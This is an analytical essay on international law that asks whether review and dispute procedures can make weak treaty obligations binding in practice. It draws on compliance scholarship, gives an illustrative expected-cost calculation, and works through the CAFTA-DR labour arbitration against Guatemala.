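# Can Review and Dispute Procedures Enforce Weak Treaty Obligations?

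## Weak obligations and the procedures attached to them

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010) reports about 3,000 multilateral treaties and 27,000 bilateral ones. Many treaties contain thin obligations, which are duties that require very little. For example, a state may promise to do what it already does, to take "appropriate measures" that the treaty does not specify, or to meet a target it sets for itself.

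No world government makes states keep their promises, so negotiators often add review or dispute procedures to treaties. The parties may have to report on their own conduct, answer one another's questions, admit inspectors, or accept the ruling of a panel or court. Treaties sometimes attach elaborate procedures to weak obligations and almost no procedure to demanding ones. Asking whether a strong procedure can make up for a weak obligation therefore requires separate terms for the two.

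### Two ways of taking an agreement apart

Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates three properties that people conflate when they call an agreement strong or weak. Legality is whether the agreement is legally binding. Substance, which other scholars call depth, is how far the agreement requires states to depart from the status quo. Structure consists of the provisions for monitoring conduct and punishing breach. Substance and structure vary by degree, but on this account a state either has accepted a legal obligation or has not.

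The three vary separately. The 1988 Basel Accord, on how much capital banks must hold, has no legal force, yet many countries implement it. Governments often use non-binding agreements. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) studies American practice using two databases that together hold more than 3,000 of them.

Depth can also differ between parties to the same agreement. Raustiala expects powerful states to shape commitments to their liking, so an agreement of moderate average depth may require little change from a strong party and a great deal from a weak one.

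Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, divide the subject differently. "Legalization" is their word for how law-like an arrangement is, and they measure it on three dimensions:

- Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds a state, so that its conduct comes under the general rules and procedures of international law.
- Precision is the degree to which a rule defines unambiguously the conduct that it requires, authorises or forbids.
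- Delegation is the authority that states grant to third parties to interpret and apply the rules, to resolve disputes and possibly to make further rules.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on obligation, precision and delegation. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority.

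A loosely worded obligation can still constrain states if it is binding and backed by strong delegation. Abbott and colleagues rank many such arrangements as virtually equal to full legalization. Their example is the founding treaty of the European Economic Community, which prohibited agreements between firms that distort competition but did not list every such agreement. European courts interpreted the prohibition case by case and the Community's other institutions issued regulations, which together built up a large body of law. The loose wording did not leave member states free, because they no longer had the authority to decide what it meant. American negotiators recognized this effect at the 1998 Rome conference that created the International Criminal Court, and pressed for precise definitions of each crime to avoid granting the court broad authority.

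Most international rules have no such court. When a rule is vague, the states it governs usually interpret it themselves. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* lists this practice, "autointerpretation," among the informal ways states loosen their treaties.

The two schemes only partly overlap. Abbott and colleagues leave out how stringent a rule is and whether states comply with it. They exclude compliance because a definition of legalization that included it would make it impossible to ask whether legalization produces compliance. Raustiala leaves out precision, arguing that precise rules are not inherently better and that their significance depends on the institutions that review conduct. Both omissions are reasonable, but a study of weak obligations needs both Raustiala's "substance", to identify duties that require nothing new, and the "precision" of Abbott and colleagues,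 to identify duties whose requirements nobody can determine.

### Four kinds of thin obligation

A shallow obligation requires conduct that the state had already adopted or planned. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia agreed to reduce their strategic nuclear warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. Raustiala quotes a White House fact sheet stating that the treaty "codifies the deep reductions" the two presidents had already announced. The obligation was shallow even though the cuts were large, because depth is how much a rule requires beyond what the state would have done without it.

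A vague obligation leaves open what counts as performance. The labour side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, required its parties to "provide for high labor standards". Abbott and colleagues consider many such clauses too general for anyone to meaningfully assess compliance, and they think the vagueness is usually deliberate rather than the result of bad drafting. A vague rule can still be demanding, however. In their example, drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A "drive slowly" sign may bring them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 changes nothing.

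A self-set obligation requires a state to have a target but lets the state decide what the target is. Article 4 of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, requires each party to prepare, communicate and maintain a national contribution to cutting emissions, which the party sets itself. Parties must also pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving their contributions, but the treaty does not require them to succeed.

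A conditional obligation may be clear and even demanding, but failing to meet it counts as a breach only when some further condition holds. Under the free trade agreement between the United States, Central American countries and the Dominican Republic, a party that fails to enforce its own labour laws breaks the agreement only if the failure is sustained or recurring and affects trade between the parties. Other treaties suspend a duty when a state invokes its security. How much a condition weakens an obligation depends largely on who judges whether the condition is met. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict certain rights when this is "necessary in a democratic society", and a court checks whether it was. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Abbott and colleagues call that clause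 self-judging, because the withdrawing state alone decides whether such events have occurred.

Treaty clauses are often weak in more than one way. The 1992 climate convention requires a state to act to limit greenhouse gases only after considering its own "development priorities, objectives, and circumstances", which makes the duty both vague and conditional.

A strong procedure should do more for some of these duties than for others. It should help most with vague obligations, because a tribunal can supply the missing content. Raustiala points to an arbitration between the United States and Britain in which the arbitrators had to decide what "best efforts" meant in the two countries' air services agreement. But if judges read more into a text than governments believe they accepted, the burdens of compliance may outweigh its benefits, and Helfer expects widespread violation in that case.

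A tribunal can do much less with a shallow obligation. It will nearly always find that the state has complied, so its only use is to make it harder for the state to retreat later. With a self-set obligation, a procedure can require the state to set a target and publish it. A stiff penalty for missing the target might backfire by giving every government a reason to choose a lower one next time. With a conditional obligation, the complainant must prove an extra fact and may lose even where nobody doubts the underlying conduct. Where the condition is self-judging, the tribunal may have little left to decide.

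### The steps of a procedure

Suppose two states have agreed to keep a shared river clean, and a chemical plant in the upstream state begins to discharge waste. Any procedure must get through five steps to do something about the plant.

The first is the trigger, the party or event that starts the procedure. Under general international law, only a state injured by the breach may complain, and the downstream government may have reasons to stay quiet, such as a gas contract with its neighbour. Some treaties therefore let private persons complain, give the task to a secretariat, or set a date on which examination begins automatically. Private access appears to make legal institutions more expansive, according to work by Keohane, Moravcsik and Slaughter that Abbott and colleagues cite.

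The next step is fact-finding. Someone has to establish what the plant discharges, and the upstream state controls access to the plant. The treaty must then be interpreted to decide whether the promise of a "clean" river forbids this chemical at this concentration. After that, a body with the authority to do so has to make a finding on whether the state has broken the rule. The finding may be binding or only advisory, and a committee that needs the accused state's consent may never reach one.

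The final stage is the remedy, which follows a finding of breach. Under general international law, the offending state should restore what it damaged if it can. Otherwise, it owes money for material harm or an apology for other harm. An injured state that obtains none of these may take limited countermeasures, such as suspending benefits of equivalent value.

A procedure that works well at four steps can still be useless because of the fifth, and general rankings make this easy to miss. Abbott and colleagues grade dispute settlement on a scale that runs from pure political bargaining through mediation, non-binding arbitration and binding arbitration to courts that private parties can approach directly. The scale covers who may start a case and who decides it, but not who may inspect the plant. Monitoring appears only on a separate scale for rule-making and administration.

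Review and dispute procedures differ mainly in what triggers them. A review procedure regularly examines every party's conduct through reports, questions or peer assessment, without anyone having to allege a breach. A dispute procedure begins with an allegation of breach and may run from consultations to a binding ruling. In the title of a 2004 article on North American environmental cooperation, Raustiala used a common political science metaphor for this contrast: police patrols, which make their rounds whether or not anything is wrong, and fire alarms, which someone has to pull.

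Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is complying with the agreement. It can serve either procedure, and in arms control it often makes up most of the process. Some environmental treaties instead have a non-compliance procedure, in which a committee set up under the treaty helps, presses or penalises a party that falls short. The procedure under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does not go as far as third-party dispute settlement, but Abbott and colleagues say it appears to have had some effect on behaviour.

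### Compliance and effectiveness

States comply with a rule when their conduct matches it, and the rule is effective if it changed that conduct. Drivers who would travel at 50 anyway comply with a limit of 55, but the limit has no effect on them. Conversely, a state that promises to cut a pollutant by half and, with great effort, cuts it by 40 per cent has breached a rule that substantially changed its behaviour.

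The distinction is especially important for weak obligations, because states can comply with them easily. Perfect compliance with a shallow treaty, which requires little change in behavior, is not evidence that the treaty's procedure works. If a treaty is vague, it may be impossible to determine whether states have complied.

Effectiveness is much harder to observe, because it requires an estimate of what the state would have done without the rule. Simmons describes two obstacles. States write treaties for particular purposes, so a change in conduct may come mostly from those purposes rather than from the treaty. States also choose which treaties to ratify, so those that join may have meant to behave well anyway. She judges the statistical methods for both problems highly imperfect. Comparing members with states outside the treaty can also understate its effect, because outside states may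 absorb its norms without ratifying it.

### How common dispute provisions are

About half of international agreements contain some provision for disputes, judging by a random sample of 234 from the United Nations Treaty Series (Koremenos 2016). The sample covers economics, the environment, human rights and security. The provisions range from encouragement of friendly negotiation to mandatory adjudication. Less than a third of the environmental agreements have them, and the share is about twice as high among the human rights agreements. Of the agreements with formal procedures, 80 per cent also explicitly encourage informal settlement.

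Just over half of the agreements in the sample provide for monitoring by the parties, an outside body or both. Intergovernmental organisations have a formal role in monitoring 63 per cent of the disarmament agreements, but less than a quarter of other security agreements. Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements formally provide for punishment, compared with a much lower share of the environmental and security agreements.

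Human rights agreements show that treaties often combine weak obligations with dispute procedures. These agreements are on average far less precise than economic agreements. By the time they entered into force, states had attached reservations, which exclude or modify particular duties, to 32 per cent of them, compared with 1 per cent of economic agreements. Yet many human rights agreements contain dispute provisions.

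Helfer observes that most treaties in a related random sample of 142 were bilateral, so these counts may be a poor guide to large multilateral regimes. An agreement without a dispute clause is not necessarily weak. Koremenos argues that states do not create authority to settle disputes when they are unlikely to need it, and wrote in an earlier conference paper that extremely precise wording may make such a clause unnecessary. If that is right, treaties with and without dispute clauses address different problems, and simply comparing their compliance rates would reveal little about the clauses.

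The table classifies some of the main regimes by what they require and by the procedure attached to those requirements. The grades are rough and based on the treaty texts, which practice does not always match.

| Regime | Substance | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Labour chapter of the US–Central America trade agreement | Thin: conditional on an effect on trade | Strong: arbitration between states, with a monetary penalty |
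| Investment treaties | Thin: vague standards such as "fair and equitable treatment" | Strong: binding arbitration that investors can start |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Demanding, in broad wording | Strong: binding judgments, open to individuals |
| World Trade Organization agreements | Demanding, mostly precise | Strong: binding rulings, then suspension of trade benefits |
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | Thin: vague and gradual | Weak: reports and non-binding findings |
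| Paris Agreement | Thin: self-set | Weak: reports and expert review, no penalty |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Demanding and precise | Strong: routine and challenge inspections |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Demanding | Weak: consultation and complaint, no routine inspections |

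## Why a procedure might or might not make states comply

Whether a procedure changes what a state does depends partly on why states break treaties. Regular questions and some practical help may be enough if most violations are accidental or happen because states lack the means to comply. But states that break treaties because they benefit from it can ignore any procedure that does not make violations less beneficial. International lawyers and political scientists have argued over these two explanations since the early 1990s. Both sides think violations are fairly uncommon, but they disagree about why.

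### The managerial school

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, adopt the working assumption, which they say cannot be proved, that states have a general propensity to keep their agreements. They give three reasons for it. First, governments have limited time for decisions, so ministries follow an existing rule unless circumstances have clearly changed, and an official who proposes open violation has to overcome that habit. Second, treaties come out of long negotiations within and between governments, so the terms usually suit the states that accept them. Third, officials take legal obligation seriously, as the years they spend on treaty wording suggest.

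On this view, most apparent breaches have causes other than defiance, such as ambiguous rules. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade treaty before the World Trade Organization, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, US trade lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own sales, nominally by choice. The United States imposed no official quota, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it had broken the rule.

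Another cause of noncompliance is incapacity. A state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 per cent must change the conduct of power companies and drivers, which takes legislation, technical staff and money. The third cause is time. Social and economic change is slow, so a state may fall behind a treaty's schedule without defying the treaty.

Critics of this position, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), named it the "managerial school" in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They summarise its advice as better dispute resolution, technical and financial assistance, and more transparency. Transparency is especially important because a government expects to gain less from a breach if it expects others to discover it, even if no sanction follows. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

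This theory is encouraging for vague obligations, since a committee that keeps asking what a clause means may eventually produce an answer the parties share. But some of Chayes and Chayes's evidence suggests that governments also exploit ambiguity. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required the United States and the Soviet Union to place certain radars on the periphery of their territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably allowed, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this silence contributed to the decision to put a later radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. If they were right, the vague wording had let the Soviet government test what the United States would tolerate.

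Governments also rarely write the managerial remedy into their treaties. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, found that only six of 234 randomly sampled agreements offered assistance to parties that might struggle to comply and one offered rewards, while 77 provided for punishment. She uses a broad definition of punishment that includes a right to complain to the United Nations Security Council. She also acknowledges that states may arrange assistance informally, so the figures cover only what negotiators wrote down, which may differ from what works.

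### The enforcement school

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good and that penalties have had little to do with it, but they reject the conclusion that penalties do not matter. They compare the problem to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and finds about equally few in both. But the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, so she cannot judge the value of rehearsals without allowing for the difficulty of the music. Similarly, nobody can judge the value of penalties from compliance rates without allowing for the depth of the treaties, because states choose what to promise and seldom negotiate promises that they expect one another to break.

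The formal version of the argument uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, yet each does best by cheating while the other cooperates. Two states begin with tariffs of 100 per cent and consider treaties that cut both tariffs by the same amount. If one cheats, the other responds by abandoning the treaty for a number of periods. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. The threat of abandoning the treaty for two periods is enough to deter cheating when the cut is 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent abandonment is not enough when the cut exceeds about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs that Downs and colleagues assumed, but deeper agreements need harsher punishment whenever the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty.

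The punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation benefited it, whatever the harm to the victim. It can also come from outside the treaty. Downs and colleagues include informal linkage between issues, unilateral measures by one state, and enforcement through domestic law.

If they are right, treaties without enforcement should mostly be shallow, and many are. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number the two sides already had or were building. The second allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Victor's *Enforcing International Law* finds a similar pattern in environmental law. When he wrote, only two of the major multilateral environmental agreements had active compliance mechanisms, yet compliance was high wherever anyone had measured it. In 1985, European states promised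 to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent from their 1980 level within eight years. Several met the target almost as soon as they signed, because they were already regulating the gas to clean up city air.

Some arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder to reconcile with the theory. One eliminated a whole class of missiles in Europe, and another cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. Neither treaty had formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties may have been shallower than they looked, because the Soviet system, the baseline for comparison, was disappearing. They may be right, but a defender of the theory could explain away almost any deep treaty this way, because nobody can observe what the parties would have done without it.

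Downs and colleagues also examine whether confusion or incapacity explains breaches. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and its parties broke it repeatedly. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons although the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. The treaty's undefined terms, such as "naval base", do not explain the overweight ships. In fisheries, rich countries were often the main violators of international catch rules, and they could have monitored their own fleets if they had wanted to. Downs and colleagues picked these cases as counterexamples and do not claim that they are typical, so the cases show that calculated breach occurs but not how common it is.

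Oil pollution from tankers is a better test because the same regime tried two approaches. From 1954 to 1978 it limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and they discharged roughly three to thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the equipment was expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Port authorities could now bar or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Managerial writers stress the gain in transparency, since an inspector can see a tank in port but not a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues stress detention. The new rule changed the duty, the evidence and the penalty at once, so we cannot separate their effects. The case does suggest that procedures work better when inspectors can easily check whether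 a duty has been met.

Even Downs and colleagues think that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more to promote cooperation than all dispute resolution and enforcement combined. They focus on enforcement because governments know more about how to adjust it than about how to change prices or beliefs.

### Why states leave enforcement out

In a survey cited by Guzman (2003) in *The Design of International Agreements*, only 20 of 100 treaties contained dispute resolution provisions, and 12 of those were investment treaties. Koremenos found a much higher share, perhaps because she also counted provisions that encourage friendly negotiation. Governments should want penalties if penalties make deeper cooperation possible. Guzman explains why many treaties still omit dispute resolution by looking at who benefits from a penalty.

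A firm that breaks a contract pays damages to the other firm, so the penalty causes the pair no overall loss. The penalty for breaking a treaty is mostly lost reputation. Future partners trust the state less and offer less in exchange for its promises, but the injured state gains almost nothing from this. A dispute clause therefore makes breach less likely but increases the two states' combined loss from each breach that still happens.

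Guzman illustrates this with two states that each gain 5 if both comply and nothing if both breach. Without a dispute clause they comply half the time, so each expects 2.5. A clause adds a reputational loss of 2 to every breach, so it benefits the states only if it raises the chance of compliance above about 64 per cent. At 60 per cent, each state expects 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2, which is less than it would expect without the clause. At 70 per cent, each expects 2.9.

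The same reasoning can lead states to choose weak duties. Suppose ambitious terms are worth 100 to two states together, with an even chance of a breach that would reduce that value by 30 through lost reputation. The expected value is 85. Weaker terms worth 95, with a 10 per cent chance of the same loss, have an expected value of 92, so the states choose them. If this is right, weak duties and missing penalties can come from the same calculation, and the parties to an existing treaty might not have accepted its duties if penalties had been attached. The argument depends on states being unable to pay each other money damages, which would work like a contract penalty. Guzman says states almost never provide for such damages and does not claim to know why.

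Domestic politics gives governments another reason to keep penalties low. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, describes Downs and Rocke's argument that governments in the GATT could not predict when a domestic industry would demand protection they could not refuse. They wanted other states to keep the rules, but they also wanted to avoid severe punishment for their own future violations. They therefore preferred mild penalties, even though this meant accepting a less demanding treaty.

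Strong enforcement can also make it harder to reach an agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states must settle the terms before they can enforce them. If both sides expect an agreement to last, each has more reason to hold out for better terms because it will have to live with them for a long time. The conditions that make a treaty enforceable can therefore delay it. By the same logic, governments may quickly sign a text they expect to be able to ignore.

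Victor adds that environmental negotiators learned the wrong lesson from their early successes. They usually set commitments first, postponed enforcement and then relied on mild measures or none. This seemed to work mostly because the commitments were so modest that few governments had a reason to break them. Politicians facing public pressure could sign a treaty that looked significant but required little action. Postponing enforcement also did lasting harm, because governments that already had commitments to worry about would accept only a mild procedure. Victor argues that this happened with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. He concludes that the usual approach is a poor guide to a problem such as global warming, where compliance would be expensive.

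### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation can show when a strong procedure makes up for a weak duty. The numbers are invented. Suppose a government is considering a policy that would gain it 10 units and that arguably breaches a treaty. It compares this gain with the following cost:

Expected cost of breach = chance of complaint × chance of proof × chance that the conduct counts as a breach × chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

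Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The table compares four cases, all with a penalty of 100.

| Case | Complaint | Proof | Counts as breach | Penalty follows | Expected cost | Does the policy pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague duty, weak procedure | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 | Yes |
| Clear duty, weak procedure | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 12 | No |
| Vague duty, perfect procedure | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 20 | No |
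| Duty does not cover the conduct, perfect procedure | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

In the first case, the government expects to lose 3 and gain 10, so it goes ahead. Clearer wording alone would deter it. So would a procedure that made complaint, proof and penalty all certain, even though the tribunal would probably still find that the vague wording permits the policy. But if the duty does not cover the conduct at all, the expected loss is zero however good the procedure is, so improving the procedure would not deter the government.

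Because the chances of the steps multiply, fixing only one step may achieve little. Starting from the first case, the expected cost rises to 6 if a complaint is certain, to 5 if proof is certain, and to 6 if a penalty is certain. None of these changes alone is enough to make the state comply. A government that relied only on a larger penalty would have to raise it from 100 to more than 333.

The calculation also shows how both schools can be right about the record. Suppose the government would gain only 2 from the policy, because the treaty requires little beyond what the government already intended to do. The weak procedure in the first row, with its expected cost of 3, would then deter breach. An observer would see a vague treaty, a mild procedure and good compliance, and might recommend the same design for a treaty under which breach is worth 10, where it would not deter breach.

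Two of the numbers can change over time. A court that repeatedly interprets a vague clause may raise the 0.2 for later disputes, as the European courts did with competition law. A negotiated amendment could raise the zero. A very bold tribunal could too, but it would risk the backlash that Helfer expects against overreaching judges.

The formula leaves out several things that affect real decisions. The first is reputation, which Guzman describes as collateral that a state pledges with each promise. A state can lose some of its reputation when a tribunal finds a breach, even if no penalty follows. Vague wording probably protects reputation too, because other governments cannot be sure that the state broke its word.

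Domestic politics is another omission. An adverse ruling can help a government that wants to comply but faces opposition at home. Simmons reports that concessions tend to be politically easier when an authoritative third party requires them. Some governments make international commitments partly so that it is harder for them to give in to powerful domestic interests. But those interests may offer political leaders more for a breach than any realistic penalty would take away.

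Retaliation outside the treaty can also increase the penalty for a violation. According to Downs and colleagues, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation, independently of any GATT action, in half of the cases it took to the GATT between 1974 and 1994. Dai argues that the expectation of punishment played an important role in compliance with some American–Soviet arms agreements that had no formal enforcement provisions. But fear of retaliation can also protect the violator. An injured state may let a breach pass because it will need the violator's support later, or because it does not want to start a cycle of reprisals. Either reason lowers the chance of complaint in the formula.

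The calculation also assumes that the state can comply. If a ministry has no inspectors and no money to hire them, a larger penalty will not change its conduct, but assistance might.

### Selection effects in compliance data

It is hard to settle the argument by counting how often states comply, first because it is unclear what to count. Chayes and Chayes ask how a researcher should weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against what they call its "unbroken respect" for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Every state keeps countless obligations each day by doing nothing, so there is no natural way to count its chances to comply. Chayes and Chayes therefore argue that evidence could not confirm either the claim that states usually comply or the claim that they comply only when it suits them.

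A second problem, which the orchestras illustrate, is that weak promises are easy to keep. Chayes and Chayes give an example of full compliance with poor results. The members of the international whaling convention kept to its catch quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Compliance with rulings is easier to measure, since a researcher can count how many losing states did what a tribunal ordered. But the disputes that reach a ruling are unusual. Simmons notes that only governments willing to make concessions are likely to submit to an authoritative decision, which would make tribunals look more effective than they are. Early settlement can distort the figures in the other direction. As Guzman points out, the parties can keep negotiating even after formal proceedings begin, and the existence of a procedure may change what they settle for. If a government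 withdraws a measure the day after it receives a complaint, the procedure may have worked, but there will be no ruling to count. If the easy disputes settle early and the stubborn ones go to a ruling, the compliance rate will understate the procedure's effect. Researchers cannot tell from that rate alone which bias is larger.

Comparisons of treaties with and without penalty clauses have a similar problem. Koremenos expects negotiators to add penalties where the parties have strong incentives to cheat. Treaties with penalties may then have more breaches than treaties without them, even if the penalties prevent many breaches. Some treaties without penalty clauses may also be enforced informally, and a researcher who only counted clauses would classify them as unenforced. For example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no formal punishment provisions, although the incentives to cheat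 are large. Koremenos argues that its parties understood that punishment was possible and deliberately kept it informal.

Comparing one regime before and after a rule change avoids some of these problems, because the parties and the subject stay much the same. The tanker agreements allow such a comparison, but governments rarely change a procedure without also changing the duty. When they created the World Trade Organization, for example, they lowered many trade barriers and took away the losing state's power to block a ruling. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without the stronger procedure. The timing fits their theory, but it does not show how states would have behaved after only one of the two changes.

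## Labour complaints under trade agreements

Many trade agreements contain a chapter on labour rights, because employers who can ignore labour law may undercut those who obey it. Three of these chapters protect much the same freedom to form unions and bargain collectively, but they differ in wording, in how a case starts and in what happens to the losing side. Comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much each feature matters, because the accused governments (Guatemala, South Korea and Mexico) also differed in wealth, politics and dependence on the complainant's market.

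The International Labour Organization (ILO), mentioned in the table, is the United Nations agency that sets labour standards.

| | US–Central America agreement | EU–Korea agreement | Rapid response mechanism, US–Mexico–Canada Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Enforce the country's own labour laws | Respect ILO principles; make efforts to ratify ILO conventions | Protect union rights at each covered workplace |
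| Role of trade | Complainant must prove an effect on trade | None | Workplace must make traded or competing goods or services |
| Who starts a case | A government, here after a complaint from unions | A government | A government, usually after a petition from a union |
| Remedy | Annual payment by the state, with a cap | Recommendations | Tariffs, penalties or an import ban on the workplace's goods |

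### The United States against Guatemala

In April 2008, the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and six Guatemalan unions complained to the US Department of Labor that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws. Only governments can bring cases under the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, known as CAFTA-DR, so the unions needed the US government to act for them. The United States requested consultations in 2010 and an arbitral panel in August 2011. The two governments then repeatedly suspended the arbitration while they negotiated. In April 2013, they signed an 18-point enforcement plan, in which Guatemala promised measures including stronger inspections and better enforcement of court orders. The United States later decided that Guatemala had not done enough and resumed the arbitration in September 2014.

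The three arbitrators on the CAFTA-DR panel ruled for Guatemala in June 2017, more than nine years after the unions complained. Their report, *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017), interprets the disputed clause phrase by phrase. Article 16.2.1(a) requires each party to "not fail to effectively enforce its labor laws", but a failure breaches the article only if it belongs to a "sustained or recurring course" of conduct, which can consist of failing to act, and if it affects trade "between the Parties".

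Guatemala first argued that the duty applied only to its executive branch, because the agreement defines labour laws as those "enforceable by action of the executive body". This argument would have defeated most of the American case, which concerned labour courts. The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel rejected it. The definition describes which laws count, but any branch of the state can fail to enforce them.

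#### "Fail to effectively enforce"

The United States argued that a government must achieve employers' compliance. The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel thought that hardly any country could meet that standard, since an employer may not know the law or may hold out despite heavy fines. The panel instead decided that a government must compel compliance reliably enough that employers will generally obey the law and can reasonably expect others to do the same.

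The panel said that high compliance does not always prove effective enforcement, because a law that requires little seldom needs enforcing. Downs and colleagues make the same point about treaties. Overall, the panel interpreted a vague phrase as fairly demanding, which one would expect a tribunal to be able to do.

#### "Sustained or recurring"

Guatemala argued that a "course" of inaction meant a deliberate policy. The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel disagreed and required no proof of intent. The failures had to form a line of connected behaviour, similar enough over time or place that the similarity was not random. The number of failures alone would not establish this. For example, if an inspectorate handles 20,000 complaints a year and misses 30 for unrelated reasons, those 30 failures may still be isolated.

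#### "In a manner affecting trade"

Guatemala and the United States disagreed most about the phrase "in a manner affecting trade". Guatemala wanted proof that its failures to enforce labour law had changed the prices or volumes of traded goods. The United States said that showing a change in conditions of competition was enough, and that any failure that lowered an exporter's labour costs would cause such a change.

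The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel took a position between them. It held that a failure affects trade if it gives "some competitive advantage" to an employer engaged in trade between the parties. The employer can be of any size. The complainant does not have to show a change in prices, because an employer may keep the savings as profit, and it does not have to measure the advantage precisely or obtain the employer's accounts. But the complainant must show that the employer exports to another party or competes with imports from one, that the failure affected the employer, and that the effects were large enough to be an advantage. The panel thought some savings would be too small or too brief to qualify.

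Guatemala also argued that "between the Parties" meant trade among all seven countries at once. The panel found no purpose for this restriction and ruled that an effect on trade between any of them was enough.

#### What the United States proved

Guatemalan law protects workers from reprisals as soon as they file a list of bargaining demands with a labour court. If an employer dismisses them anyway, the judge must order their reinstatement within 24 hours of their complaint and fine the employer. If the employer disobeys, the judge must raise the fine and then refer the matter for prosecution. The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel found that courts had issued such orders and then failed to enforce them for 74 workers at eight worksites. The failures lasted from about three and a half months to six years.

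The panel called it a "close question" whether these failures formed a course of inaction. The judges' duties were so precise that repeated failure to perform them did not look random, but 74 workers at eight sites over about five years was a small number. The panel assumed for the sake of argument that there was such a course, then considered whether the failures had affected trade.

| Employer | Business | Failure proved | Effect on trade |
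|---|---|---|---|
| ITM, NEPORSA, ODIVESA, RTM | Loading ships at the Port of Quetzal | Unenforced orders at all four, covering 25 workers at NEPORSA | Not proved: no evidence that exporters gained an advantage |
| Avandia | Clothing | Nine organisers dismissed; none properly reinstated after about nine months | Proved |
| Fribo | Clothing | 15 workers reinstated after three months, seven without back pay | Not proved: no evidence of harm to union organising |
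| Alianza | Clothing | One worker not reinstated | Not proved: too few workers |
| Solesa | Rubber | Two workers not reinstated | Not proved: no adequate evidence of exports to the region |

In November 2006, Avandia dismissed all nine members of a new union's provisional executive committee, just as the workers tried to start collective bargaining. A court ordered the company to reinstate them, but nine months later it had given two of them inferior jobs and had not taken back the other seven. The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel had no direct evidence of how this affected the other workers, but it inferred that losing every leader must have stopped the union's attempt to organise. This spared the company the risk of collective bargaining for a substantial period, which gave it a competitive advantage.

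The United States had more to prove about the port, because the loading companies did not themselves compete with foreign ports. It had to show that unpaid wages and weak unions had lowered the companies' costs, that the companies had passed the savings on, and that the savings were large enough to help exporters. It produced no evidence of how much loading added to exporters' total costs. The panel also would not assume that competition had forced the companies to cut their fees, because a quasi-governmental body ran the port and contracted with them.

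The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel held that the failures that affected trade had to form a sustained or recurring course by themselves. The eight failures might have formed such a course, but the United States had not shown that the course affected trade. The failure at Avandia did affect trade, but it was a single case. The panel therefore found that Guatemala had not breached the agreement, although its courts had left 74 workers without the reinstatement or pay they were owed.

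A second claim, about labour inspections, failed earlier. The United States alleged that workers from 70 coffee farms had filed more than 80 complaints and that inspectors had handled them badly. The panel considered only conduct up to the American request of August 2011, which excluded most of the inspection allegations. It found one failure proved, which was that the labour ministry had not followed up after Fribo obstructed inspectors in September 2007.

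#### How the evidence weakened the case

In its CAFTA-DR complaint against Guatemala, the United States removed identifying details from workers' statements because the workers feared reprisals. It asked the Secretary-General of the World Bank's investment arbitration centre to confirm that the edited documents matched the originals. Guatemala objected that it could not answer anonymous accusations. The arbitral panel admitted the statements but often could not tell who had been dismissed or how a witness knew what had happened. The United States alleged that the courts had failed 33 workers at Alianza, but it proved only one case.

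The panel had no power to order either side to produce evidence. It also refused more than 2,700 pages that the United States submitted after the hearing, because American officials had not explained why they could not have included them in their first filing. The pages included what the United States said were the original court orders against Solesa. The panel could therefore confirm only two of the 49 Solesa workers' cases in the American claim.

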